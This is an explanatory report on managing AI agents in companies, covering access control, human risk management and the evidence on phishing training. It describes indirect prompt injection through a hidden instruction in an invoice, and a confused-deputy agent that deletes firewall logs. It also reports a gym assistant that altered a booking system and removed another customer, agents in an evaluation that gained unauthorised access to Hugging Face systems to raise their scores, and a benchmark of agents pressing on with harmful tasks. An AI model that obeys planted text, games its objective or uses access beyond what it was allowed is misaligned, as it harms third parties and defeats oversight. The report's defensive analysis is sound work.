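# Managing AI agents as a workforce: identity, permissions, guardrails and oversight in organisations

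## AI agents and the access controls companies already use

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools to achieve a goal. An agent with access to the mail system can send an email itself, whereas a chatbot only drafts it for the user to send. Companies now connect agents to their mailboxes, databases and payment systems, and some of those agents run continuously without anyone monitoring them.

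Organisations already control who can do what on their computers, with one set of controls for employees and another for ordinary software. Agents resemble both in some ways. Some security firms and analysts propose treating agents roughly as staff, for instance by extending human risk management (measuring the security risk that individual employees create and face) to agents. Many of them sell the products such a programme would need, so it helps to look first at what an agent consists of and what the existing controls do.

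### One agent, one night

The agent in this example is invented. The list of its parts follows the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together.

A wholesaler runs an agent that handles supplier invoices. The finance team wrote the agent's goal, which is to match each invoice to a purchase order and schedule the correct ones for payment. At 23:40, after the team has gone home, a supplier's email reaches the accounts mailbox. The email is a trigger, a condition that starts the agent without anyone pressing a button.

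A program that developers often call a scaffold gathers the goal, the email and a list of available tools, and passes them as text to a large language model, a system trained to continue text. The model can only return more text, so it cannot open a file or move money itself. When that text includes a request to look up purchase order 4417, the scaffold runs the lookup and passes the result back to the model, which then produces the next request. A single invoice might take dozens of these exchanges.

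The tools are the purchase-order database, the accounting system and outgoing mail. The agent can use each one only because somebody gave it an account or a key. The data sources are whatever the agent can read, including orders, the supplier register and perhaps the web. The agent also has a memory, a store of notes from earlier runs. It contains a note from March that this supplier bills freight separately, so tonight the agent doesn't flag the extra line as an error. Another invoice is sixty pages long, so the agent creates a sub-agent, a second agent with a smaller job, to compare the line items. The sub-agent also needs access, either its own or the first agent's.

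At 02:15 the agent finds a total higher than the order. It writes to the supplier to ask why, and the run stops. A minute later the supplier's software replies, which triggers a new run.

Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. For example, an invoice might include, in white text on a white background, a notice that the supplier's bank details have changed and an instruction to update the supplier register and release all outstanding payments. A clerk would never see this text, but the model receives it in the same stream as the finance team's goal, and nothing reliably marks which sentences the model should obey. If the model follows the hidden instruction, the agent changes the register using its own valid credentials.

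Security writers call this version indirect because the attacker plants text where the agent will find it, rather than typing the instruction to the agent as in the direct version. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that gets a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. At the wholesaler, anyone who knows the address of the accounts mailbox can send text to a program that has access to the payment system.

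### What "always-on" adds

Many agents work only while a person has them open. An always-on agent runs continuously, or starts itself on a trigger, without a person opening each session. It remains able to act at any time, though the model may well be idle most of the night.

When an employee logs in, the system checks who they are, and it withdraws access when they log out or the session times out. The invoice agent's access lasts until somebody remembers to remove it, unless an engineer builds in an expiry.

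An AI agent also has no set working hours, so companies lose a crude but easy way to spot suspicious activity. If a clerk's account edited bank details at 04:31, a security team would have a decent reason to phone the clerk. The same edit by the invoice agent would look normal.

Memory that persists between runs makes errors and attacks last longer. Suppose the agent doesn't pay anyone at 04:30 but saves a note that the supplier's bank details have changed. If somebody deletes the email on Wednesday, the note will still be there on Thursday, and restarting the agent won't clear it.

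Finally, triggers give outsiders some control over when the agent runs. A supplier, customer or attacker can start it by sending it something, as often as they like and even when the finance team is asleep.

### The controls in place

The vocabulary of access control predates agents, and the rest of the subject depends on it.

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, using a password, a fingerprint or a cryptographic key. Authorisation determines what that party may do. A clerk who logs in correctly but finds the payroll folder locked has been authenticated but is not authorised to open the folder.

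A service account is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person, such as the account a nightly backup uses. The program reads the account's password from a file or a digital vault, so nobody has to type it. An access token is a piece of data that a system issues after authenticating someone. The holder then presents the token with each request instead of the password. Tokens usually cover a limited set of actions and expire. OAuth is a widely used standard for issuing and delivering tokens, and it already governs much agent access. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, relies on OAuth for authorisation, as Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

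Least privilege is the rule that an account gets only the access its task needs. Zero trust is the design principle that a system shouldn't trust a request just because it comes from inside the company's network. The system checks each request individually, even if it has just let the same account through.

### Built for people and for fixed programs

Engineers developed these controls with two kinds of user in mind.

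One kind of user is a person who logs in. The company knows who she is and gives her access that fits her job. It accepts that this access will be somewhat too broad, because nobody can list in advance every file a clerk will need. To prevent misuse of the extra access, it relies on her judgement and on a manager being able to ask her about it afterwards.

The other is a program that repeats fixed steps. A backup script, for example, exercises no judgement, so an engineer can read the code, see that it uses two folders and one server, and grant it access to only those. If the script tries to access a third folder, something has gone wrong and an alarm can go off.

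A model produces the invoice agent's steps during the run, partly from text that strangers wrote. No code lists those steps in advance, as it would for a script, though companies will be tempted to classify the agent as a script because it is software with stored credentials. An agent that needs the order database and the mail system tonight may also need the contracts archive tomorrow to handle a disputed invoice. These changing needs make it more like the clerk, but the company has much less reason to trust it with the overly broad access it gives her.

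The difficulty is clearest with least privilege. An agent with narrow access stalls on the first unusual invoice, while one with wide access can misuse everything it reaches if it follows an instruction hidden in an email. In a request for comment open from February to April 2026, Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also ask what would count as strong authentication for an agent. The request is decent evidence that, in early 2026, the body that writes much of the US government's security guidance did not consider the matter settled.

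Authentication works better, but only in a narrow sense. The agent's key proves that the request to change the bank details came from the agent, but it doesn't show what led the agent to make it, which is what the company most needs to know at 04:31.

Checking permissions only once, at the start, is also a weakness, though it is tolerable for a script that does the same thing every night. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent, similar to the wholesaler's, with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviewed the agent's permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's permissions, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the actions ran under the agent's account.

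The old controls are still useful. According to the same guidance, governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents, but organisations should still handle agents within their existing security frameworks instead of inventing a separate discipline. These positions are compatible because some controls act on the account, regardless of who or what is using it. An expired token, for example, stops an agent as well as it stops a clerk or a script. The doubtful controls are those that rely on a fact about the user, such as a clerk going home at six or a script's code being the same tomorrow.

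### How many agents, and how much they can do

The best recent figures on the adoption of AI agents come from McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI and so benefits if adoption looks widespread. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted between 4 May and 8 June. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at about 22 per cent.

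These figures come from employees and executives describing their own firms, and "at least one function" is a low bar. The survey defined agents as systems that can plan and execute several steps in a workflow autonomously. That definition includes coding assistants that programmers watch constantly as well as invoice agents that nobody watches, so the 40 per cent figure does not measure the use of always-on agents. Cost may limit their use, since about a fifth of respondents said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI.

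How much one agent can do on its own is harder to measure. The usual measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long the task takes skilled people. The time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance falls to 50 per cent.

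METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures task difficulty, in the hours a person would need, and not how long an agent can act alone, though people often misread it that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish in one night a job that would take a clerk days. At a 50 per cent horizon, an agent's chance of success still varies from task to task. METR looked at how GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of a little over two hours, performed on tasks of about that length. It always succeeded on roughly a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

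By May 2026 the best models had outgrown the test, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Its researchers added much longer tasks in an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing figures from The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He also reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so a week is a rough figure, but the length of tasks that models can finish is almost certainly increasing.

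In the same update, METR tested the models on work that can't be checked automatically, and they did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR had the models design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

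Figures from actual workplaces are lower as well. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 its agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, without human intervention. These shares were up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. OpenAI also found that work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on Epoch's own tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

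Much of invoice handling sits at the favourable end of this range, because the sums either match or they don't. Spotting the hidden line in the 04:30 email does not, because it requires a judgement about who is entitled to give the agent orders. When a company gives an agent longer tasks, the agent also takes more steps, and usually uses more systems, between human checks. A clerk's permissions are an odd fit for an agent that can complete a week's worth of steps before the working day starts and occasionally reports a botched job as finished.

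The wholesaler could start with the controls it already has by giving the agent an identity separate from any employee's, a short-lived token and a limit on payments. Whether that is enough depends on which of the controls companies use for staff still work for an agent, and on what has to replace the rest.

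## Whether human risk management can be extended to agents

Much of the case for managing agents as staff comes from firms that sell human risk management, or HRM. Forrester, a company that sells market analysis and grades vendors, introduced HRM in 2022 and in 2024 gave that name to the market previously called "security awareness and training". Until then, companies in that market had mostly bought annual videos, quizzes and fake phishing emails that tested who would click.

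Forrester's *Human Risk Management MythBusters* defines HRM as measuring a person's risk and intervening based on the result. The measure has four inputs: identity, security behaviours and events, digital footprint and exposure, and awareness. For a clerk at the wholesaler, identity would cover who she is and what her accounts can reach. Security behaviours and events would include a link she clicked or a suspicious email she reported. Her digital footprint and exposure would depend on how much outsiders can learn about her and how often attackers write to her, and awareness would be what she knows about the threats. Software turns these into a measure of risk and triggers an intervention chosen for her, such as a short lesson, a stricter policy on her account, or a workflow for her manager to review whether she still needs access to the supplier register.

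HRM is broader than training. It is meant to reduce the risk people face as well as the risk they create, so a clerk whom attackers target heavily can score badly without doing anything wrong. Forrester also says that HRM works, but supports this only with its analyst's repeated observation of lower risk and higher productivity, without figures. There is better evidence on phishing training, which is one part of HRM.

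### Evidence from phishing trials

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing sent to 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health during 2023. The organisation had randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked the link saw an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, the click opened a lesson, which was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either generic or adapted to the email the person had just clicked on. All five groups received the same ten emails over the period, so a low click rate caused by unconvincing emails could not be mistaken for an effect of training.

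The trained groups' failure rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. After adjustment for the email, the month and earlier failures, their odds of clicking were 9.5 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.905, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). Training probably had an effect, but the choice of email mattered far more. Under 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while almost 31 per cent clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56 per cent of the staff had clicked at least once.

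Employees also had to complete an annual security course that used material from KnowBe4, one of the firms now proposing to extend HRM to agents. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently someone had taken the course and whether they failed. Nobody randomised when people took the course, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups.

The effect was probably small partly because few employees read the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of failing later than those who received one and didn't finish it, although those who finished may already have been more careful.

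Phishing training has also done poorly in other trials. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that the usual training did not make them more resilient, and could even make them more susceptible. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) partly explains this. Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three simulated emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks to test the effects of the lesson, the reminder and the threat of consequences separately. A warning about consequences worked at least as well as a lesson, and rewards for reporting phishing made no observable difference. They concluded that the benefit comes from periodically reminding people of the threat, since susceptibility has more to do with attention than with knowledge. That conclusion is consistent with a more encouraging 2017 experiment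 by Jensen and colleagues, summarised in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), in which mindfulness training beat both extra rule-based training and no training in a test ten days later.

An HRM vendor could fairly reply that these results are the reason to move beyond awareness training, and that HRM directs help to the people who need it most. But that requires past behaviour to identify those people, which it did poorly at UC San Diego Health, where hundreds of employees avoided seven simulated phishing emails and fell for the eighth. In the later experiment, Lain and colleagues found that compulsory training brought no significant improvement among the most susceptible employees.

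None of these trials tested HRM's other interventions, such as removing access that a clerk no longer needs. These interventions may well work better, and they don't depend on teaching anyone.

### The argument for extending HRM

The argument has three steps:

1. Agents hold credentials, act with some discretion and cause security incidents, as staff do.
2. Companies screen, train and review staff to control those risks.
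3. So companies should screen, train and review agents.

In KnowBe4's *Why Your Human Risk Management Strategy Can't Ignore AI* (2026), Bryan Palma complains that companies have "screenings, training, oversight" for humans but nothing comparable yet for agents. Living Security's *AI Changed Workforce Risk. Here's How Human Risk Management Adapts* (2025) compares agents to new employees who have no managers, performance reviews or offboarding. Both firms sell human risk management software, so treating agents as part of the workforce gives their products more to cover.

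The first step is mostly right. The wholesaler's invoice agent has its own key to the accounting system, and nobody wrote down in advance the steps it will take tonight. It is less clear how often agents cause incidents. KnowBe4 cites a 44 per cent increase in AI-related incidents, but doesn't say what period the figure covers or who counted the incidents.

The weak point in the argument is the move from the second step to the third. To the extent that screening, training and review work on staff, they work partly because people remember what they learned, have something to lose, and are not exact copies of one another. A control that relies on any of these facts may fail on an agent. The argument treats the personnel process as a whole, but each control in it has to be assessed separately.

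Living Security's *What Governance Model Works for Humans and Agents?* (2025) proposes a "single workforce risk model" with five principles. The model treats people and agents as equal identities, each with an accountable owner. Each gets only the access it needs, for the shortest time possible. The company logs every action in a standard format, applies stricter controls to accounts that could do more damage, and regularly checks whether each account still needs its access.

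These are good principles, and the wholesaler should probably adopt all five. But they are access management principles and would suit a backup script equally well. Only the claim that software can interpret behaviour is specific to HRM. Living Security says that an HRM platform can detect the intent behind an agent's requests for more access, but offers no test of this. It also describes HRM platforms that monitor agents as they do humans as a future development.

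KnowBe4 expects HRM's behavioural detection to extend to agents. Its examples are people who rely on AI output without verifying it, sensitive information exposed through prompts, and misleading content that AI amplifies. The first two are largely about how employees use AI, which HRM is reasonably well placed to measure.

The idea also has supporters outside the security industry. In the Harvard Business Review article *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) argues that a company should manage an agent more like a new recruit than a new piece of software. Managers would define the agent's job, its limits and who is accountable for it, then check its work regularly and add more agents gradually. This is sensible advice, and nearly all of it would still apply without the comparison with employees.

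### From hiring to dismissal

Before hiring a clerk, the wholesaler might check her references and criminal record. The equivalent for an agent is testing it before deployment, along with some checks on the supplier. The wholesaler can test an agent more thoroughly than it could test a job applicant. Over a weekend, it can run the agent through ten thousand old invoices, some with false instructions planted in them, on a copy of the accounting system that can't pay anyone.

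The test result doesn't stay valid for long, though. An attacker will write something that the test didn't include, and the supplier may replace the model that was tested. Even an unchanged model can be inconsistent. METR found that GPT-5 sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same task. So screening works for agents provided the company repeats it after every change to the model, instructions or tools. Repeating the test and checking a sample of the agent's recent work is also the sensible way to do a performance review.

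Onboarding gives a new clerk duties, limits, accounts and a manager. An agent gets written instructions, permissions and perhaps an owner. Permissions work as well for the agent as for the clerk, because the accounting system enforces them, but instructions are less reliable for the agent. A clerk whose manager tells her never to change bank details because of an email will usually remember who told her, whereas a hidden sentence in an invoice may override the same rule for an agent. Important limits therefore belong in the accounting system. Onboarding agents would still help many companies, since KnowBe4 reports that many lack a basic inventory of their agents, what they do and what data they can reach.

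The wholesaler can add a warning about false bank details to its agent's instructions, and the warning will be present in every run of every copy, whereas the hospital staff closed most lessons almost at once. If the value of human training lies in the reminder, as Lain and colleagues concluded, an agent can have that reminder permanently. But the model may not follow the warning when an attacker's text contradicts it. The agent also won't improve after failing a simulated attack unless an engineer changes something. Training an agent therefore means changing software, and the company should test each change as it would any other software change.

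Discipline is the part of human risk management that transfers least well to agents. The wholesaler can prevent further harm from an agent by suspending it, cutting its permissions or replacing its model, but none of these measures deters it. A warning works on the clerk because she expects to be there next month and wants to keep her salary. An agent's choices do not depend on any such stake, so a threat in its instructions is only more text, which may or may not change the output. The closest thing to a real penalty is retraining, in which a developer adjusts the model to make the bad output less likely, but the supplier usually controls that.

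This matters because human risk management relies heavily on deterrence. In the 2024 experiment, warnings worked as well as lessons, and most clerks know that stealing from the supplier account ends in dismissal or court. Without deterrence, the company has to make theft impossible, or at least limit how much can be stolen, by other means.

Offboarding can be extended to agents, since revoking a credential stops an agent as surely as it stops a former employee. But when an employee resigns, the personnel department starts the process, whereas nothing equivalent prompts anyone to revoke an agent's access when its project ends.

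### A risk score for a clerk and an agent

HRM centres on risk scoring, and KnowBe4 wants to score agents as well as people. Suppose the wholesaler scores a clerk and an invoice agent with the same access. The figures and weights below are invented. Each input runs from 0 to 100, and a higher number means more risk.

| Input | Weight | Clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: what the account can reach | 0.4 | 80 | 80 |
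| Behaviours and events | 0.3 | 40 | 20 |
| Exposure to attackers | 0.2 | 60 | 60 |
| Lack of awareness | 0.1 | 30 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 59 | 50 |

The agent scores better on behaviour because it fell for 2 per cent of the simulated attacks, while the clerk fell for 10 per cent, which is about the median failure rate in the hospital trial. The agent also gets full marks for awareness because it can answer any quiz about phishing. Based on this score, the wholesaler would treat the clerk as the greater risk.

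Now an email arrives with false bank details for 600 suppliers. If the clerk believes it she can change about 12 records an hour, whereas the agent can change all 600. Somebody notices after an hour. The expected number of altered records is

p × r × t

where p is the chance that the email succeeds, r is the number of records altered per hour and t is the number of hours until somebody stops it. For the clerk this gives 0.10 × 12 × 1 = 1.2 records. For the agent it gives 0.02 × 600 × 1 = 12. The account with the lower risk score does ten times the expected damage, because nothing in the score measures speed.

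Limiting how fast the agent can change records would reduce the expected damage. If the accounting system accepts only 12 changes an hour from the agent's account, the same formula gives an expected damage of 0.24 records, a fifth of the clerk's. The agent remains just as gullible, and its HRM score might not change.

Copies of an agent can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose the wholesaler has twenty branches with a clerk in each, and an attacker emails all of them. If the clerks decide independently, about two will fall for the email, and the chance that all twenty will is negligible. Twenty copies of the agent would share a model and a set of instructions. In the extreme case they would all react alike, so there would be a 98 per cent chance that none of them falls for the email and a 2 per cent chance that all of them do.

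That is still an improvement on average, with 0.4 branches fooled instead of two. But the attacker can try again with new wording. If each of fifty versions has an independent 2 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, and any version that succeeds will fool every branch. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because models vary somewhat from run to run and people are not fully independent either. The vacation email fooled nearly a third of its recipients, though still not all of them.

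Employees who recognise a phishing email can also warn the company. In the 15-month experiment, Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports allowed the company to detect new phishing campaigns quickly. Among twenty clerks, someone will probably phone the IT department, but twenty identical agents that have all accepted the email will give no warning. A checking agent built on the same model may also miss what they missed.

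Scoring each account on its own history hides this shared weakness. If the agent in one branch accepts a false instruction, its score gets worse while the other nineteen stay at 50, even though all twenty have the same weakness. It would be better to rate the combination of model, instructions and tools once, then multiply that rating by the agents' speed, the number of copies and the time it takes to stop them. This is a good way to measure risk, but it is closer to how companies handle product defects than to how they assess individual employees.

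### How the label affects the person checking

An agent cannot be held accountable for its mistakes, so someone else must be, and calling the agent an employee may obscure who that is. RedMonk, an analyst firm, argues that phrases such as "AI teammate" and "AI coworker" reveal how vendors want people to think about agents.

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested the effect of the label directly. They first surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, recruited through a research firm's expert network. Thirty-one per cent said their leadership presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said their organisation listed agents on its organisational or workflow charts. As an illustration, the researchers invented an accounts-payable agent, "Heath Ledger", with a job title and monthly performance reviews. It does roughly what the wholesaler's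 agent does, except that a human manager must approve each payment. The label matters most where, as here, the safeguard is a person reading the agent's work.

In the experiment, each manager had twenty minutes to review the same five documents, which contained deliberate errors. The researchers told one group that an AI tool had produced the documents, another that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that the author was a human employee named Alex. Bedard (2026) registered the three labels and the main outcomes in advance in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*.

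Across the 813 managers in the final analysis, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. But among managers whose organisations already had agents on their organisation charts, error-detection scores were about 16 per cent lower when they believed that an AI employee, rather than an AI tool, had written the drafts. The score combines the share of errors they caught with the share of their flags that were correct. With the "AI employee" label, these managers also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 more to the AI system, and their requests for an additional reviewer rose by 22 percentage points from a base of 50 per cent. The "human employee" label produced no comparable drop in error detection.

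One explanation is that managers regard a draft as their own work when they use a tool, but as somebody else's when they supervise an employee. That is partly fair with a human employee, who can be sacked for poor work. With ALEX-3, responsibility shifts from the manager to something that can't be held responsible, a mismatch that Wiles and colleagues call an "accountability wedge".

The finding is plausible but fragile. If 23 per cent of the final sample also came from organisations with agents on their charts, the subgroup has fewer than 200 people, divided among three labels. Such organisations are also larger on average and more often in technology or finance. The researchers found that company size, the technology industry and managers' daily use of AI did not reproduce the pattern, but other differences could still explain it. The rise in requests for another reviewer isn't obviously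 bad either. Managers in this subgroup caught only 37 per cent of the errors even with the "AI tool" label, so a second review was often a good idea.

Popular accounts have made the result sound stronger. Fortune (2026) reported that managers who reviewed an AI employee's document found fewer errors, without limiting this to the subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports 18 per cent fewer errors in a study of more than 1,200 managers, also without mentioning the subgroup. BCG is a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, and several of the researchers work at its think tank. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* is more careful and reports that the differences across the full sample were not significant.

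On present evidence, the label probably does little harm in a company that uses it casually, but may weaken checking in one that has built it into its structure. It also seems to have little benefit. Leaders give increasing AI adoption as one of their main reasons for using the label, but Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, summarising the same experiment, report that it did not meaningfully increase people's intention to adopt AI.

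In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles advises that a person should own every agent and answer for what it does wrong. Living Security also asks for a designated owner for each agent. The critics and the vendors agree on this point, though legal liability is a separate matter.

### A narrower job for HRM

Forrester takes a more modest position than the vendors. It says that HRM should not govern agents directly and does not replace AI governance or the tools that record what agents do. Its job would be to connect four kinds of risk signal:

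- Human risk comes from what people do and experience, such as a clerk receiving a burst of phishing emails.
- Agent activity risk comes from what agents do, such as editing the supplier register at 04:31.
- AI system usage risk comes from how people use AI systems, for example by pasting a contract into an unapproved chatbot.
- Agent relationship risk comes from how people and agents interact, as when a manager approves everything an agent sends her.

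Forrester named the human risk management (HRM) market and has an interest in its survival, so its refusal to say that agents fall under HRM is somewhat more credible. However, Forrester offers no evidence that connecting these signals prevents incidents.

The fourth signal is the most promising because it concerns something that neither an agent's log nor a clerk's phishing record would reveal alone. Suppose the wholesaler requires a clerk to approve every change of bank details, and she has approved the last 200 without opening one. The agent's log looks normal because every change has been approved, and so does the clerk's record because she has passed every phishing test. Together, they show that the approval step has stopped working. HRM software could reasonably spot this and send some of her approvals to a colleague, while the accounting system holds the payments until someone has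 reviewed the changes.

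## What is lost when the worker does not hesitate

A clerk at the wholesaler who could misuse the supplier register usually doesn't, and the accounting system is only part of the reason. She may get stuck, notice something odd, or worry about losing her job. The company didn't design these obstacles or write them into any policy, but it relies on them. Before it gives her work to an agent, it needs to know which of them will still apply.

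Hesitation, in this sense, is whatever makes a person stop before or during an action. The word covers at least five things:

- She gives up when something blocks her. If the contracts archive rejects her login three times, she phones the helpdesk or does something else, and never discovers that an old test account would have let her in.
- She doubts an instruction. An email that demands payment to a new account by noon looks wrong, so she rings the supplier. This prevents some fraud and a good many plain misunderstandings.
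- She refuses on conscience. If her manager tells her to backdate an invoice, she may say no, even if nobody would ever find out.
- She fears the consequences. Someone forgot to lock the salary folder, but she doesn't open it because the system might record her name.
- She is slow and gets tired. At six she goes home with most of the job undone, which gives somebody time to notice a mistake before it reaches all 600 suppliers.

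An agent may lack some of these and have others. It doesn't need to feel doubt or fear, because stopping the action protects the company whether or not the agent feels anything.

### The argument from willpower

Forrester's *Introducing AEGIS*, a post promoting the firm's framework of security controls for agents, argues that companies will miss their users' readiness to give up. When a system gets in the way of people's work, they try a few alternatives, some of them bad for security. Forrester traces shadow IT, the software that staff use without the IT department's approval, to this habit. But people's motivation and ability run out, and then they escalate, call the helpdesk or drop the matter. Developers build agents to overcome obstacles, so agents keep trying. Security teams that spent years blaming users for clicking on links will lose the protection that those users' limits gave them.

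Forrester principal analyst Jeff Pollard made a related point in *Intent Is The New Epicenter Of Agentic Security* (August 2026), warning that agents will take paths nobody explicitly programmed. The AEGIS post contains no measurements, and Forrester sells the full report behind it, so the argument needs support from other sources.

An agent's persistence depends on the limits somebody sets on its steps, time or spending, so Forrester is wrong to call agents' willpower "infinite". In experiments described below, researchers stopped agents after 15 or 50 steps. Running an agent all night also costs money. Still, an agent could make 200 attempts at a task because somebody left a setting blank, and a clerk's patience can't be changed that way.

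The post also claims that an agent's ability increases with each action. That is true in a limited way. Every error message gives the agent some information about the system it is working on, but the model normally stays the same during the run.

### Three attempts and two hundred

Suppose the invoice agent needs a contract and the archive won't let it in. It looks for another way. Each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of finding an unintended route, such as an administrator's password in a shared file. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

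1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance per attempt and n is the number of attempts. A clerk who tries three times has a chance of 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. An agent that tries 200 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, and it passes one half at the 69th attempt. To hold the agent to the clerk's 3 per cent, the company would have to reduce the chance per attempt to about 0.015 per cent. If all the routes were equally easy to find, that would mean closing roughly 65 out of every 66.

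The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the assumption that attempts are independent matters more. If only one archive in ten has an unintended route, and each attempt on such an archive has a 10 per cent chance of finding it, the average chance of success across all archives is still 1 per cent for one attempt and about 3 per cent for three. But for 200 attempts it is only about 10 per cent, because nine archives in ten have no such route to find.

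Independence can fail in other ways too. An agent that tries the same wrong password under twelve account names has probably not made twelve independent attempts. If a system locks the account after five failures, the overall chance of success stops at about 5 per cent. But an agent that learns from error messages may make its fiftieth attempt much better than its first, and then 87 per cent is too low.

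Comparing one agent with one clerk is also a little unfair. Twenty clerks who each try three times make 60 attempts, with a 45 per cent chance that at least one of them finds a route, and clerks tell each other what works. Office staff have always got around restrictions this way, but an agent might make as many attempts in one night as the whole office would make in months.

So Forrester's argument is sound where an unintended route exists. Otherwise, a persistent agent mostly wastes money, provided it can't damage anything while it tries.

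### The firewall logs and the gym class

In its guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical organisation whose agent installs software patches and has broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch on every device and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both. It deletes the logs because its own permissions allow that, although the insider is outside the privileged IT group. Security writers call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy.

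A human technician would have had several reasons to pause. "Clean up" might mean archive, compress or delete. Installing a patch doesn't require touching the logs, which an investigator would want to read if something went wrong. An experienced technician would probably have asked what the man meant, though a new one who was eager to help might have deleted the logs at once. The agent lacked doubt, which people have in very different amounts. The organisation also made an ordinary permissions mistake by letting an agent that installs patches delete logs, which it had no need to do. Narrower access would have prevented the harm even though the agent lacked doubt.

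The gym case comes from an ABC News report of 10 August 2026, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about it the next day. An AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse.

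Doubting the instruction wouldn't have helped, because there is nothing suspicious about wanting to book a gym class. A person would have stopped for other reasons. Most gym members don't know how to alter a booking system and would settle for a place on the waiting list. A member who did know how might feel bad about pushing a stranger off the list, or worry that the gym would ban him.

The Directorate treats the case as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated objective through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intent. In another example from its guidance, an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts.

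The booking system should not have let one customer's assistant remove another customer. That flaw may have mattered little when the only users were people booking classes, who had no interest in probing the software. The Directorate now warns providers of online services that agents might exploit such weaknesses quickly and on a large scale. The incident fits Forrester's argument well, but it is a single case, reported second-hand, and the Directorate doesn't say how many approaches the assistant tried first.

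*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) describes a more serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber security evaluation gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to improve their scores.

### Agents that go ahead anyway

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often agents carry on when they should stop. They call this tendency blind goal-directedness, meaning that an agent pursues a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in the circumstances.

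One set of 90 tasks tests agents that operate a desktop computer. In a third of them, the instruction looks harmless until the agent sees the context. For example, the user asks it to post the contents of a file as a comment, and the file contains a death threat. Another third are ambiguous. The user asks for "a script" that tidies a folder, but the folder holds two scripts, and agents often guess from the names, run one and delete every file. The rest are contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access.

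The researchers tested nine models, allowing at most 15 steps per task. Another model judged whether the agent set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it finished. On average, agents set out to do it in 80.8 per cent of tasks and finished in 41.3 per cent. The rate of setting out ranged from 63.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Two small models looked safer because they were bad at using a computer and rarely finished, but they set out to do the wrong thing as often as most of the others.

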